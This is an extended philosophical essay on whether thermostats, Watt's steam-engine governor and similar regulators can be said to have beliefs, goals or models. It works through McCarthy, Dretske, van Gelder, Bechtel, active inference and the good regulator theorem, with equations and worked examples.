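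McCarthy seems to me to have the stronger argument on the charge that minds would be everywhere, because he had not claimed that a thermostat has a mind. McCarthy (1983) argued against asking whether a machine has a mind, and preferred to consider each mental quality separately. If the definition of a mind includes most human mental qualities, the answer is no, and we lose the help that ordinary psychology can give us in understanding machines. With a theory that attributes three beliefs to the thermostat, but no reasoning, language or introspection, we can easily tell it apart from a child.

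McCarthy also compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we only ever counted sets with no members or one, but the system is simpler if it includes 0 and 1. But we include them because they obey the same rules of arithmetic as 2 and 3, and we can add them to other numbers. A person's beliefs combine too, so someone who believes that the room is cold and that the window is open can conclude that shutting the window would help. The thermostat has only one of its beliefs at a time and concludes nothing from it, which weakens the comparison. It is therefore not obvious that its states are the simplest kind of belief.

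Searle's demand for a direction of fit is more serious than his list of moods, since many ordinary human beliefs are neither nervous nor superstitious. The thermostat has parts that seem to meet this demand. The strip changes with the room's temperature, like the detective's record, while the contact stays where it is, like the shopper's list, and the heater brings the room to the matching temperature. But the detective's record is *supposed* to match what the shopper buys, and we still have to ask what makes the same true of the strip and the room.

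### Who connected the strip to the heater

The philosopher Fred Dretske's 1988 answer depends on two questions about the thermostat. The first is why the furnace came on at seven o'clock, and the answer is that the room cooled and the strip bent. The second is why a bending strip turns on a furnace at all, when it could have rung a bell or done nothing. Dretske called the answer to the second question a *structuring cause*. In a thermostat, the structuring cause is that a designer connected the strip to the furnace because the strip's shape indicates the temperature.

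Dretske accepted that the strip thereby acquires the function of indicating the temperature, so it can misrepresent it. But the connection exists because the designer knew what the strip indicates and wanted a device that would keep a house warm. Dretske held that a state is a genuine belief only if what it indicates helps to explain why it causes what it does, without the explanation relying on someone else's beliefs and desires. He looked for such states in animals that learn.

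One reply is that a device's history makes no difference to how it works. If a heap of scrap happened to fall together into a perfect copy of a thermostat, it would run a heater just as well, but on Dretske's account its strip would have no function and could never be wrong. This result is less odd than it first seems, because we accept it elsewhere. A pebble that weighs 498 grams is not an inaccurate 500-gram weight, even if it is physically just like one.

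Another reply is that other people's purposes explain some human habits too. A parent may drill a child to stop at red traffic lights, and the child still believes that the light is red. Dretske can answer that the child had to learn the habit. Her repeated experience of red lights, and of what happened when she stopped or didn't, helped connect seeing red with stopping, whereas the strip's exposure to cold rooms played no part in connecting it to the furnace.

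Some critics object that Dretske identified the wrong feature of the strip. A strip that warmed with the room but stayed straight would indicate the temperature equally well, yet it could never close a switch. The thermostat works because the strip's curvature changes with the temperature. This objection seems right, but it only explains more precisely why the designer chose the strip. The designer's purposes still explain why the strip is connected to the furnace.

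### Does the thermostat contain a model?

Richard Kennaway and SilasBarta argued about thermostats on LessWrong in 2009, using the word "model" instead of "belief". Kennaway had written a post arguing that a controller doesn't have to contain a model of what it controls, sense disturbances or predict the effects of its actions. He considered the assumption that it must do so the most common mistake about control systems. A room thermostat does none of these things. It doesn't sense the sun shining through the window or predict that the room will warm up. Nothing in it changes when it fails to control the temperature, for instance because the temperature outside is above the set point.

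SilasBarta responded by defining a controller as having a model of its environment if and only if the two share mutual information. By this definition the thermostat has a model, because its strip carries information about the room. If the temperature typically varies by 2 degrees around its average, and the strip's reading is typically wrong by half a degree, the formula used for the spring gives about 2 bits. The switch carries at most 1 bit, since it is either open or closed.

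Kennaway thought this stretched the word "model" far beyond its normal use. In engineering and elsewhere, he argued, a model is something whose parts relate to each other as the parts of the thing modelled do. A controller might, for example, store one number for the heater's power, another for the heat escaping through the walls, and an equation that predicts the temperature from both. A single reading has no parts that could relate in this way. He was willing to call the curve of the strip a trivial model with one variable, but a thermometer containing the same strip has the same trivial model and controls nothing. The thermostat controls the room's temperature because of its rule, "turn on if below T1, turn off if above T2", which is not a model of anything.

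Other commenters found this too quick. Vladimir Nesov said that even a rock is a model of the universe under a suitable interpretation, so Kennaway needed to say exactly what he meant. Another said the thermostat's model is a degenerate case, as a straight line is a degenerate conic section. A third said that from a programmer's point of view, a value becomes a model as soon as something else depends on it. This is a good answer to Kennaway's thermometer, because nothing in a thermometer depends on the reading. But it also shows that the definition of a model has to include how the device uses the information, and SilasBarta's does not.

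The dispute is partly about a word, but Kennaway's definition picks out a difference that we can test. If the sensor fails for an hour, a controller that has the equation for heat loss can estimate the temperature and carry on. On a frosty night it can start heating early enough to have the room warm by seven. An ordinary thermostat can do neither, however many bits its strip carries. (The *good regulator theorem*, which people often summarise as saying that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, uses the word in a weaker sense than Kennaway's.)

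Several people also pointed out that the *designer* of a thermostat has a model. One of them thought this should count in the thermostat's favour, because the device follows rules that someone worked out rationally, and a person who repeats an action she worked out years ago is still acting rationally. Kennaway agreed that the designer needs a model but denied that the thermostat contains it. Once installed, the device works only through what the designer put into it, so we can understand it by examining it, without considering how the designer thought. Designers are sometimes wrong about how their own inventions work. Another commenter concluded that the two of them agreed about everything that happens and disagreed only about how to use a word.

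I think there is more to it than that. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler but leaves the wiring unchanged. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns the cooler on, which makes the room even colder, so the cooler never turns off. The designer would see the problem at once and reverse the switch. Likewise, the person who repeats an old action can change her mind if she learns that her circumstances have changed. The designer's knowledge explains why the thermostat suits a heated room, but the thermostat can't use that knowledge when the room changes.

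### Two thermostats that behave alike

McCarthy mentioned a second way to ascribe beliefs to his thermostat, in which it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He wasn't sure which version was better, but he recommended that anyone interested in the thermometer's errors ascribe beliefs about the actual temperature. The choice matters for SilasBarta's question because "too cold" already combines a fact about the room with a standard for judging it. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees and someone turns the dial from 18 to 20. The thermostat's belief changes from "The room is OK" to "The room is too cold", although the room hasn't changed and the thermostat's goal is still that the room should be OK. So the version with three beliefs mixes belief and value. The second version separates them, but we cannot tell from the thermostat's behaviour where to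 separate them.

Imagine two thermostats in identical rooms. One is accurate and set to 18 degrees. The other is set to 20 and reads 2 degrees too high. Let T be the room's temperature, e the error in the reading and s the set point. Each thermostat turns the heater on when its reading, T + e, falls below s − 1, and turns it off when the reading rises above s + 1. In terms of the real temperature, the heater comes on when

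T < (s − e) − 1

and goes off when T > (s − e) + 1. The quantity s − e is 18 − 0 for the accurate thermostat and 20 − 2 for the other, so it is 18 for both.

| Room temperature | Accurate thermostat, set to 18: reading | Inaccurate thermostat, set to 20: reading | Reading minus set point, both | Heater, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 18 | −2 | on |
| 18 | 18 | 20 | 0 | stays as it was |
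| 20 | 20 | 22 | +2 | off |

An observer could watch both rooms for years, in any weather, and never find a difference. She might say that the second thermostat wants 20 degrees and falsely believes the room is at 20, or that it wants 18 and correctly believes the room is at 18. A third thermostat, set to 25 and reading 7 degrees too high, would behave the same way. Behaviour reveals only the difference between the reading and the set point.

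Experimenting with the dials can expose an error that grows with temperature, but not a constant one. If she turns both dials up by 2 degrees, both rooms become 2 degrees warmer. If the second thermostat instead read about 11 per cent too high, it would also show 20 in a room at 18 degrees, but turning its dial up to 22 would bring the room only to 19.8 degrees.

Opening the case of a simple bimetal thermostat doesn't settle the matter either. The switch depends on the distance between the strip and the contact, which we can change by bending the strip's mounting or by turning the dial. An electronic thermostat does store the reading and the set point as separate numbers. But if we subtract 2 from both, the heater runs exactly as before, so we still need to know what temperature each number stands for. A commenter on Kennaway's post made a similar point about more sophisticated controllers.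 We can't work out what such a controller implicitly assumes about its surroundings without first assuming what it minimizes, and vice versa.

Other facts, most obviously *calibration*, can decide between the descriptions. If a good thermometer beside the second thermostat reads 18 while the display reads 20, the display is wrong by its own printed scale. If the thermostat had no display, we could just as well say that the manufacturer printed the numbers on the dial in the wrong places.

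The *purpose* of the person who set the dial also matters. If she chose 20 because she wanted 20 degrees, the faulty reading has left the room colder than she wanted. If she turned the dial until she felt comfortable, without looking at the numbers, the room is as she wants it, and she has no reason to care whether the reading is wrong.

We may be able to tell from the device's history what its reading was meant to be about. If the strip came loose when someone knocked the case last winter, the extra 2 degrees are a fault. But an installer may have added them because the thermostat hangs beside a draughty door, where the air is 2 degrees colder than in the rest of the room. In that case, when the air is 18 degrees at the door and 20 by the sofa, a reading of 20 is true of the room, though false of the air around the thermostat.

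The child's candle raises the same difficulty. Kennaway set a problem in which the heating comes on at 20 degrees and goes off at 21, and a candle keeps the thermostat 5 degrees warmer than the room. The room cools to between 15 and 16 degrees, while the thermostat stays between 20 and 21. We say the candle has fooled the thermostat because we want the heating to warm the room. Someone who watched only the strip could say the thermostat wants to keep its own temperature between 20 and 21, and is succeeding.

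All these facts concern the people who made, installed or used the thermostat, which supports Dretske and also Searle's remark about tools. (In a living thing, biological function might supply a standard of error without any maker or user.) Still, unlike the spring, an electronic thermostat has a stored set point that we can change without altering the reading, and a reading that we can correct without altering the set point, so its organisation distinguishes the two even though its behaviour does not. But it cannot detect its own errors. A second sensor on the other side of the room would help a little. If the two sensors had always agreed and now differed by 2 degrees, something would be wrong with one of them or with the air around it, though the thermostat could not yet determine which. Dennett imagined enriching a thermostat step by step with such additions.

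## The steam-engine governor and the question of internal representation

A thermostat's switch is either open or closed, whereas the governor that James Watt adapted for his steam engine in 1788 adjusts its valve continuously. Since the 1990s, philosophers have argued about whether anything in the governor represents the engine's speed.

An engine's speed depends on how much steam it gets and how much work it has to do. If an engine drives several looms and someone connects another, they all slow down. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) points out that a worker at the steam valve could correct this, but might not react quickly enough.

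In Watt's device, the engine turns a heavy flywheel, and gears make a vertical spindle turn at a speed proportional to the flywheel's. Two arms, each with a metal ball at the end, hang from hinges on the spindle. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, so rising arms partly close it. The engine then gets less steam and slows down, the arms sink, and the valve opens again. With enough friction, these oscillations die away and the engine settles at a steady speed.

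Let θ be the angle between the arms and the vertical, ω the engine's speed and n the gear ratio, so that the spindle turns at nω. In the standard simplified model,

θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − (b/m) θ′

Iω′ = k cos θ − G.

In the first equation, g is gravity, l the length of the arms, m the mass of a ball and b the friction. In the second, I is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, k cos θ the turning force from the steam and G the load. The engine's speed appears in the equation for the arms and the arm angle in the equation for the engine, so at every moment each affects how the other is changing.

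At equilibrium nothing changes, which gives

cos θ₀ = G/k and (nω₀)² = g/(l cos θ₀).

If the arms are 30 cm long and settle at 45 degrees, the spindle turns at about 65 revolutions per minute. When the load increases by a tenth, the arms sink to about 39 degrees and the spindle settles at about 62. If the valve were stuck in its old position, the engine in this model would keep slowing until it stopped.

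So the governor does not restore the original speed. Weinberger criticises the usual claim that it keeps the speed constant, and prefers to say that it matches the supply of steam to the demand. If some other device held the speed perfectly constant, the arms would never move and the valve would never respond when another loom was added.

The governor's stability even depends on this imperfection. Small disturbances die away in the model only if

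(bI/m) × ω₀/(2G) > 1,

and ω₀/(2G) is the amount by which the engine's steady speed falls for each small unit of extra load. If the load had no effect on the steady speed, no amount of friction would make the system stable.

### Van Gelder's argument

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among cognitive scientists with his 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* Most of them thought of the mind as something like a digital computer that works on internal symbols. He wanted to show how a system could do a difficult job without such symbols.

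Van Gelder imagined a computational alternative to Watt's steam-engine governor. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how much the pressure should change, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. It would need one internal quantity for the actual speed and another for the desired speed. Watt's governor has no separate steps of measuring, comparing and calculating, and van Gelder concluded that it has no representations either.

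Van Gelder gave four reasons against saying that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, though he knew that people are tempted to say it. Three years later, Bechtel answered each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*.

Van Gelder argued that the governor has no internal representations, partly because engineers explain how it works without mentioning them. Bechtel replied that an explanation can rely on representations without using the word. Van Gelder himself explained that the arms rise as the engine speeds up and that this closes the valve, so on Bechtel's reading he too relied on the arm angle standing in for the speed. This reply is a little hasty, because every link in a causal chain depends on the one before it. The height of the linkage rod also varies with the engine's speed, and the rod moves the valve, so the same argument would make the rod a representation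 too.

Bechtel's better argument is that Watt added the arms to convert the flywheel's speed into a position, because speed cannot move a valve directly but a position can. This also answers van Gelder's second reason, that a mere correlation between angle and speed would not make one represent the other. Bechtel agreed, but held that a representation also needs a *user*, something that relies on it in order to act, and that here the user is the valve.

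Van Gelder's third reason was that the angle doesn't correlate properly with the speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed changes. As the engine accelerates, the arms may pass through 45 degrees when the spindle is already turning faster than 65 revolutions per minute. Bechtel answered that representations can be late or wrong. He borrowed the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation-leak detector that has only ever given false alarms because no leak has occurred. Its alarms still represent leaks because detecting leaks is its function.

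Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed. He considered his deepest reason to be that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle to count as representation. Bechtel saw no reason why something could not stand in for a quantity that it also helps to change. This seems right, since a cyclist can feel her bicycle leaning even though she is already correcting the lean.

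Some of van Gelder's supporters have come to doubt part of his argument. The psychology blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) says that Bechtel might have been right about part of it, though its writer had praised the argument years earlier. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people are uncomfortable calling the angle a representation mainly because the governor's parts all act on each other by force. But a sensor and a motor could replace the linkage, as they could replace the spring, and it would be odd if the angle represented the engine's speed only after that change.

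### What the angle could be wrong about

Suppose a worn belt between the engine and the spindle starts to slip, so that the spindle turns at nine-tenths of the engine's speed. With the same load, the arms still settle at 45 degrees and the spindle at 65 revolutions per minute, but the engine, which used to run at 65, now runs at about 72. On Bechtel's account, the arms misrepresent the engine's speed.

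Suppose instead that the belt is sound, and a mechanic fits a different pulley because the mill owner wants the looms to run faster. The spindle again turns at nine-tenths of its old speed relative to the engine, and the engine again runs at 72. Nothing is wrong this time, and we would say the governor has a new set point. The equations are the same in both cases, since only n has changed. As with the two thermostats, we can tell the error from the new goal only by knowing what people wanted from the machine.

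The governor is in one respect further from a separation of beliefs and values than an electronic thermostat. Rearranging the equilibrium equations gives

ω₀ = (1/n) √(gk/(lG)),

so the steady speed depends on the gears, the arms, the linkage, gravity and the load together. No part of the governor stores a desired speed that someone could compare with the actual one. Bechtel's argument therefore offers a candidate for the governor's belief, but none for its value. Weinberger notes that such details matter for the debate about whether set points are a system's own goals or something that observers attribute to it. If the governor wanted 65 revolutions per minute, it would be hard to explain why it settles for 62 when someone adds a loom.

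### The governor as an active inference agent

A more recent theory, *active inference*, gives the governor both a prediction and a goal. It is part of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*. In active inference, an agent has a *generative model*, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes in the world produce what it senses. It can reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it senses by changing its estimate of the world or by acting on the world. *Active inference, eye movements and oculomotor delays* (2016) applies this to eye movements. The brain predicts the sensations a movement would produce, and reflexes move the eye so that the actual sensations match.

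Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, rewrote the governor in these terms. They gave it the generative model

θ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − θ₀) + w.

Here x is a hidden state of the engine that supposedly produces the observed arm angle θ, while z and w are random errors. The number α sets how strongly x tends to return to θ₀, the equilibrium angle. Let μ be the governor's supposed estimate of x. The quantity it is supposed to minimise, its *free energy*, is then, for a steady estimate and leaving out terms that don't change,

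F = ½ [π₁(θ − μ)² + π₂α²(μ − θ₀)²].

The weights π₁ and π₂ are *precisions*, which are larger when the corresponding errors are smaller. The first term is the mismatch between the observed angle and the estimate, and the second is the mismatch between the estimate and θ₀. "Perception" reduces F by changing μ, and "action" reduces it by changing θ.

The estimate that makes F smallest is a weighted average of θ and θ₀. Suppose the arms are at 50 degrees, θ₀ is 45 and the two precisions are equal.

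| α | Best estimate μ | Error left for action, θ − μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.95° | 0.05° |
| 1 | 47.5° | 2.5° |
| 10 | 45.05° | 4.95° |

When α is small, the estimate μ follows the arms and leaves almost no error for action to remove. It then behaves like a belief, similar to the detective's record, which is corrected to match the basket. When α is large, μ stays near 45 degrees whatever the arms do, so only action can reduce the error. It then behaves like a goal, similar to the shopper's list, which the contents of the basket are changed to match.

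Baltieri and colleagues made α very large, so that μ equals θ₀. The angle θ₀ is then both the prediction and the goal, and the equation for action becomes

a′ = −sin θ₀ (k/I)(θ − θ₀),

which is also the ordinary equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

Baltieri and colleagues had to choose some constants to make the equations match. For example, they set the precision π₁ equal to k/I, which implies that fitting a heavier flywheel makes the governor's reading of its own arms less precise, even though the arms are no worse an indicator than before. The goal is also peculiar, because θ₀ depends on the load, so connecting another loom changes the governor's goal. They also observed that one could just as well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

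"Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder" calls looking for a generative model inside the governor a category mistake, because the uncertainties and the large α belong to an observer's description of the machine. It compares this to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then applies the appropriate force. The paper treats active inference as a useful mathematical language for relating ideas from control theory, biology and neuroscience. But describing a brain in this language is not evidence that the brain contains a generative model, since virtually any system can be described in it.

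*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) accepts this for the governor but not for brains. It distinguishes between *being* a model of the environment from an observer's point of view, as the governor is, and *having* one. Scientists are justified in saying that a system has a model if this leads to new, testable predictions.

Kennaway's definition of a model suggested testing whether a thermostat can keep working without its sensor. Watt's governor fails the same test. If the belt to the spindle breaks, the governor's arms drop, the valve opens fully, and the engine races.

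### Preferences written as prior beliefs

θ₀ has a double role because active inference treats preferences as predictions about what the agent will observe. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) explains that perception, action and learning all serve to fulfil these "prior preferences". An animal that needs to keep its body at 37 degrees has a strong prior expectation of finding it at that temperature, and acts to make that expectation come true.

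Active inference can replace the utility u(o) of each observation o with a probability,

p*(o) = e^u(o) / Σ e^u(o′), summed over all the possible observations o′,

so that observations the agent likes more become observations it "expects" more. Everything in the theory is then a probability, and no separate term for utility remains.

The obvious objection is that people often expect things they don't want. A student may be sure she will fail an exam and badly want to pass. If wanting were only a kind of confident expectation, her confidence should lead her to bring the failure about, for instance by handing in a blank paper. Expectations and desires should also respond differently to evidence. A poor mark in a practice exam gives her a reason to expect failure, but no reason to want it.

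Calling the preferences "predictions" doesn't remove this difference. *Inference to the Best Prediction* counts predictions as "best" when they enable control and keep the body's internal conditions stable. Being useful in this way is a reason to have a goal, but it doesn't make a belief true.

A defender of active inference can reply that its models of planning still contain parts that play the role of desire, even though the parts are probabilities. These models use one set of probabilities, q(o), for what the agent thinks will happen if it takes a particular action, and another, p*(o), for what it prefers. When the agent can observe the outcomes without ambiguity, it chooses the action with the lowest value of

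Σ q(o) ln [q(o)/p*(o)].

Suppose the student thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of passing if she revises and a 10 per cent chance if she doesn't. If her preferences give passing a probability of 0.9, revising scores about 1.03 and not revising about 1.76. The lower score wins, so she revises, although she expects to fail either way. If we reverse her preferences and keep her predictions the same, the scores become about 0.15 and 0, and she doesn't revise. So we can change what she wants without changing what she expects, which is what separating beliefs and values requires. These models therefore still separate the two, although the theory no longer has separate terms for them.

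The translation into probabilities can distort choices, however. If the preferred probability of passing is 0.9, a 90 per cent chance of passing scores 0 and a certain pass scores about 0.11, so the student would choose the 90 per cent chance over the certainty. An expected utility maximiser who prefers passing to failing would never do this. A modeller can reduce the problem by moving the preferred probability closer to 1.

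The reply also doesn't help with the governor, whose model has no q for the results of different actions and no separate p* for preferences. The model has only θ₀, so changing θ₀ changes both the prediction and the goal.

### Can every system be described this way?

The free energy principle is often stated as the claim that any dynamical system can be interpreted as performing Bayesian inference (updating probabilities in light of evidence) about its surroundings. If that is true, we could say that SilasBarta's spring has beliefs in this sense without examining how it works.

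In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the claim on about the simplest systems for which it could be interesting, linear systems with random noise and weak connections between their parts. The claim requires a *Markov blanket*, a set of boundary variables such that anyone who knows their values can learn nothing more about the outside of the system by examining the inside. They found that suitable systems must have no asymmetries between perception and action, a condition that would be very unusual in living things. The argument also relies on an equivalence that does not generally hold even for linear systems, because it requires the system to be effectively decoupled from its own history. They concluded that the principle, as it stood, did not straightforwardly apply even to these simple cases.

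Defenders have since revised parts of the framework. One objection is that no fixed blanket fits flames or organisms, because their boundaries move and they exchange matter with their surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many such criticisms arise because earlier work concentrated on static blankets, and it allows the boundary to move. This addresses where a system ends, but it doesn't by itself answer the complaint about the system's history.

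Baltieri and colleagues built the rewritten governor's generative model by hand and chose the constants to fit, so the rewritten governor does not depend on how this dispute turns out. For the same reason, their success with the governor is not evidence that every stable system performs inference.

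## A two-state regulator and what an observer may attribute to it

The rewritten governor has a generative model only because its observers wrote one for it. An older claim from cybernetics, that a controller cannot do its job well unless it is a model of what it controls, depends less on the observer. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, but their theorem is much weaker than the title. They concluded that a brain that keeps its owner alive must learn by forming models of its surroundings. If they were right, Watt's governor and the room thermostat would be models too, and that would settle most of the argument about them.

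### What Conant and Ashby proved

Suppose the weather outside a room is cold, mild or hot, and a regulator can respond by heating, cooling or doing nothing. The weather and the response together determine the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), summed over the possible outcomes z,

which is low when the outcome is predictable and zero when it never varies.

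The best possible regulator always responds to cold weather in a way that gives the same temperature. A regulator that sometimes gave 20 degrees and sometimes 18 could lower the entropy further by favouring the response that gives whichever temperature is already more common overall.

In an optimal regulator, then, every response to cold weather leads to the same temperature. The regulator may still choose at random between two heaters of equal power. If we remove that unneeded choice, each kind of weather gets exactly one response, so the regulator's action is a function of the weather. The whole theorem is that the *simplest* optimal regulator acts as a function of the events in the system it regulates.

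A "model" here only has to be a function of the thing modelled, which is far less than Kennaway's definition requires. The function may give the same response to different events. If one response works for every event, the function is a constant, so a brick that holds a door shut in any wind counts as a model of the wind.

The theorem doesn't cover every good regulator either. A regulator that tosses a coin between two equally good heaters is optimal, yet its actions are not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby accepted this and described such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". The proof also leaves out the goal. A room's temperature has zero entropy whether it is always 5 degrees or always 20, so a regulator can be optimal in this sense while keeping the room far too cold for the people in it.

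Kennaway objected on LessWrong that the theorem does not cover thermostats. In the usual illustration, the regulator senses the disturbance, such as the weather. A real thermostat senses only the outcome, which is the temperature of the room. The same objection applies to any other device that senses only the variable it controls.

Conant and Ashby had considered regulators that respond only to errors. A cow generates more heat when its blood cools, but its skin also senses cold air, so it can respond before its blood cools. They called waiting for the error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because some error must occur before anything corrects it. They concentrated on regulators that sense the cause of an error, but held that their theorem covers both kinds.

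Some commenters replied to Kennaway that the loop disappears if we draw it out in time, because the present temperature affects the thermostat, which affects the temperature a minute later. Kennaway answered that a thermostat has no time steps, and that even in this drawing the weather affects the thermostat only through the room. The commenters' version seems to bring thermostats within the theorem, if we count the present temperature as the event and the later temperature as the outcome. But then the theorem implies only that the simplest optimal thermostat's switch is a function of the temperature, which is unsurprising. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because between its two switching points the heater may be on or off at the same temperature.

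Control theorists have a more demanding result, the *internal model principle*. Roughly, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain something that can generate them. To cancel a steady hum, it must be able to produce an oscillation of the same frequency. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind one general version. The surroundings must change independently of the controller, which can observe the plant fully. The controller must bring the system into its target states from any starting point and keep it there. Once the system is in those states, the controller must run without responding to the plant. Finally, each state of the surroundings must go with exactly one state of the whole system, an assumption that Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate. A thermostat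 doesn't meet these conditions, because it has to keep responding as long as the room loses heat.

They then show how to attribute beliefs to a controller that does meet the conditions. They match each of its states with the set of all states of the surroundings that can occur together with it. That set is what the controller "believes" possible. The beliefs change in step with the surroundings, but observations play no part in the change, and no two different beliefs overlap. A tide clock works this way. Its hand keeps pace with the tide, so anyone who reads it can learn roughly how high the water is, but a storm surge doesn't move the hand.

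### Interpretation maps

We normally expect a belief to change with the evidence. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) turns this expectation into a definition. It starts with a machine that changes its internal state when it receives an input. An *interpretation map* ψ gives each internal state y a probability distribution ψ(h | y) over the hidden states h of the world, and this distribution serves as the machine's belief. The observer also supplies a model, κ(h′, s | h), the probability that a world in state h moves to h′ and produces the input s.

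The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs follow Bayes' theorem. When the input s takes the machine from y to y′, the new belief must be

ψ(h′ | y′) = [Σ κ(h′, s | h) ψ(h | y)] / P(s | y), summed over h.

The sum is the probability that the world produced this input and is now in state h′. P(s | y) is the total probability of the input under the machine's old belief. If this probability is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the definition allows any new belief.

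One example is a machine that stores only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input. Suppose it adds one for every head in a series of coin tosses and subtracts one for every tail. An observer can interpret it as working out whether the coin lands heads two times in three or one time in three. Every head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and every tail halves them. If the odds were even at the start, a count of k means odds of 2ᵏ to 1. Under this interpretation, at a count of 2 the machine is 80 per cent sure that the coin favours heads.

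Another observer may suppose that the coin lands heads either three times in four or one time in four. A count of k then means odds of 3ᵏ to 1, so a count of 2 means 90 per cent. Both interpretations are consistent. If someone has installed the same counter at a shop door to add people coming in and subtract people going out, a count of 2 means that two people are in the shop. Virgo and colleagues accept that one cannot choose between such interpretations from a machine's workings alone, though its designer's intentions might settle the matter. Consistency also does not depend on the world outside the machine, so a machine can have beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

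The definition excludes some attributions. If every input can take the machine from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations give it the same belief in every state. This limit is oddly sensitive to small errors. An ideal thermostat, which always responds to the same reading in the same way, is not subject to it. But if the thermostat's switch has one chance in a billion of ending up in the wrong position, whatever the reading, the thermostat can have only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues left approximate updating for later work, though any real device seems to need it.

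Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added goals and actions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which an agent acts on a world that it cannot observe fully, and earns a reward r(h, a) for taking action a when the hidden state is h. The best policy, π*, gives the best action for each belief the agent might have. A machine can be interpreted as solving the problem if its beliefs update consistently, allowing for the effects of its own actions, and if in every internal state m it takes the action

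ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the observer's interpretation. This extends the inverse optimal control used to find costs for the spring, since the observer must now find both beliefs and costs that make the behaviour optimal.

### A thermostat in a room with three temperatures

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a new version of Conant and Ashby's claim using a simpler kind of belief, a set of possibilities without probabilities. They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent's state x determines its action a = r(x). The action and the environment's state y determine the sensor reading s and the environment's next state y′. After the reading, the agent's next state is u(x, s), so the system moves from (x, y) to (u(x, s), y′).

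In this example, a room can be at 17, 19 or 21 degrees. In one time step, heating raises the temperature by 2 degrees unless the room is already at 21. Without heating, the room cools by 2 degrees unless it is already at 17. The heater runs when the thermostat's single contact is closed. The sensor registers only whether the room is now above or below 20 degrees. It closes the contact below 20 and opens it above.

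| Contact | Room | Heater | Next room | Next reading | Next contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 17 | on | 19 | below 20 | closed |
| closed | 19 | on | 21 | above 20 | open |
| closed | 21 | on | 21 | above 20 | open |
| open | 17 | off | 17 | below 20 | closed |
| open | 19 | off | 17 | below 20 | closed |
| open | 21 | off | 19 | below 20 | closed |

The observer then chooses a *good set* G, the combinations of agent and environment that count as success. Suppose success means a room at 19 or 21, whether the contact is open or closed. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty subset of G that the system never leaves once inside. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. In this room, (closed, 19) and (open, 21) lead to each other, so they form a regulating set.

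The observer can now read the thermostat's beliefs from R and its norms from G:

ψ(x) = every y for which (x, y) is in R

φ(x) = every y for which (x, y) is in G.

On this interpretation, the thermostat believes the room is at 19 when its contact is closed and at 21 when the contact is open. In both states, its norm is that the room should be at 19 or 21.

To check that the beliefs update consistently, imagine a person who knows that the room is in one of a certain set of states. She takes the thermostat's action, sees its reading, and works out which states the room could be in now. The thermostat's next belief must include all of these states. It may also include others, which amounts to forgetting something she could have known.

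The contact is open at first, so the belief is 21 and the heater is off. The room cools to 19, and the reading becomes "below 20". That reading is also consistent with 17, but a room that was at 21 can only have cooled to 19. The contact closes, and the belief that goes with a closed contact is 19, which matches the room. The heater then warms the room to 21, the contact opens, and the belief becomes 21 again.

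Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs built from a set of combinations are consistent exactly when the system cannot leave the set. If (x, y) is in the set, the agent considers state y possible when it is in state x. If the next combination (x′, y′) is also in the set, the agent will consider y′ possible when it reaches x′, which is all that consistency requires.

The check fails if we add (open, 19) to R. With its contact open, the thermostat would then believe that the room is at 19 or 21. After a step without heat and a reading below 20, the imagined person has to allow for 17 or 19, but the belief that goes with a closed contact is still only 19. The table shows the same failure, since (open, 19) leads to (closed, 17), which is not in R.

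R lies inside G exactly when every belief lies inside the corresponding norm. Every good regulator can therefore be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently and that always imply its goal is met. This includes an animal that regulates only its own temperature, whose beliefs are still about its surroundings even though its good set concerns its body.

The thermostat has one other regulating set for the same goal. The observer can form it by adding (closed, 21) to the original R, because (closed, 21) leads to (open, 21). The belief attributed to a closed contact then changes from "19" to "19 or 21", although the thermostat and the room are the same as before. When the contact closes after a reading below 20, the imagined person would know that the room is at 19, so on this interpretation the thermostat has forgotten it.

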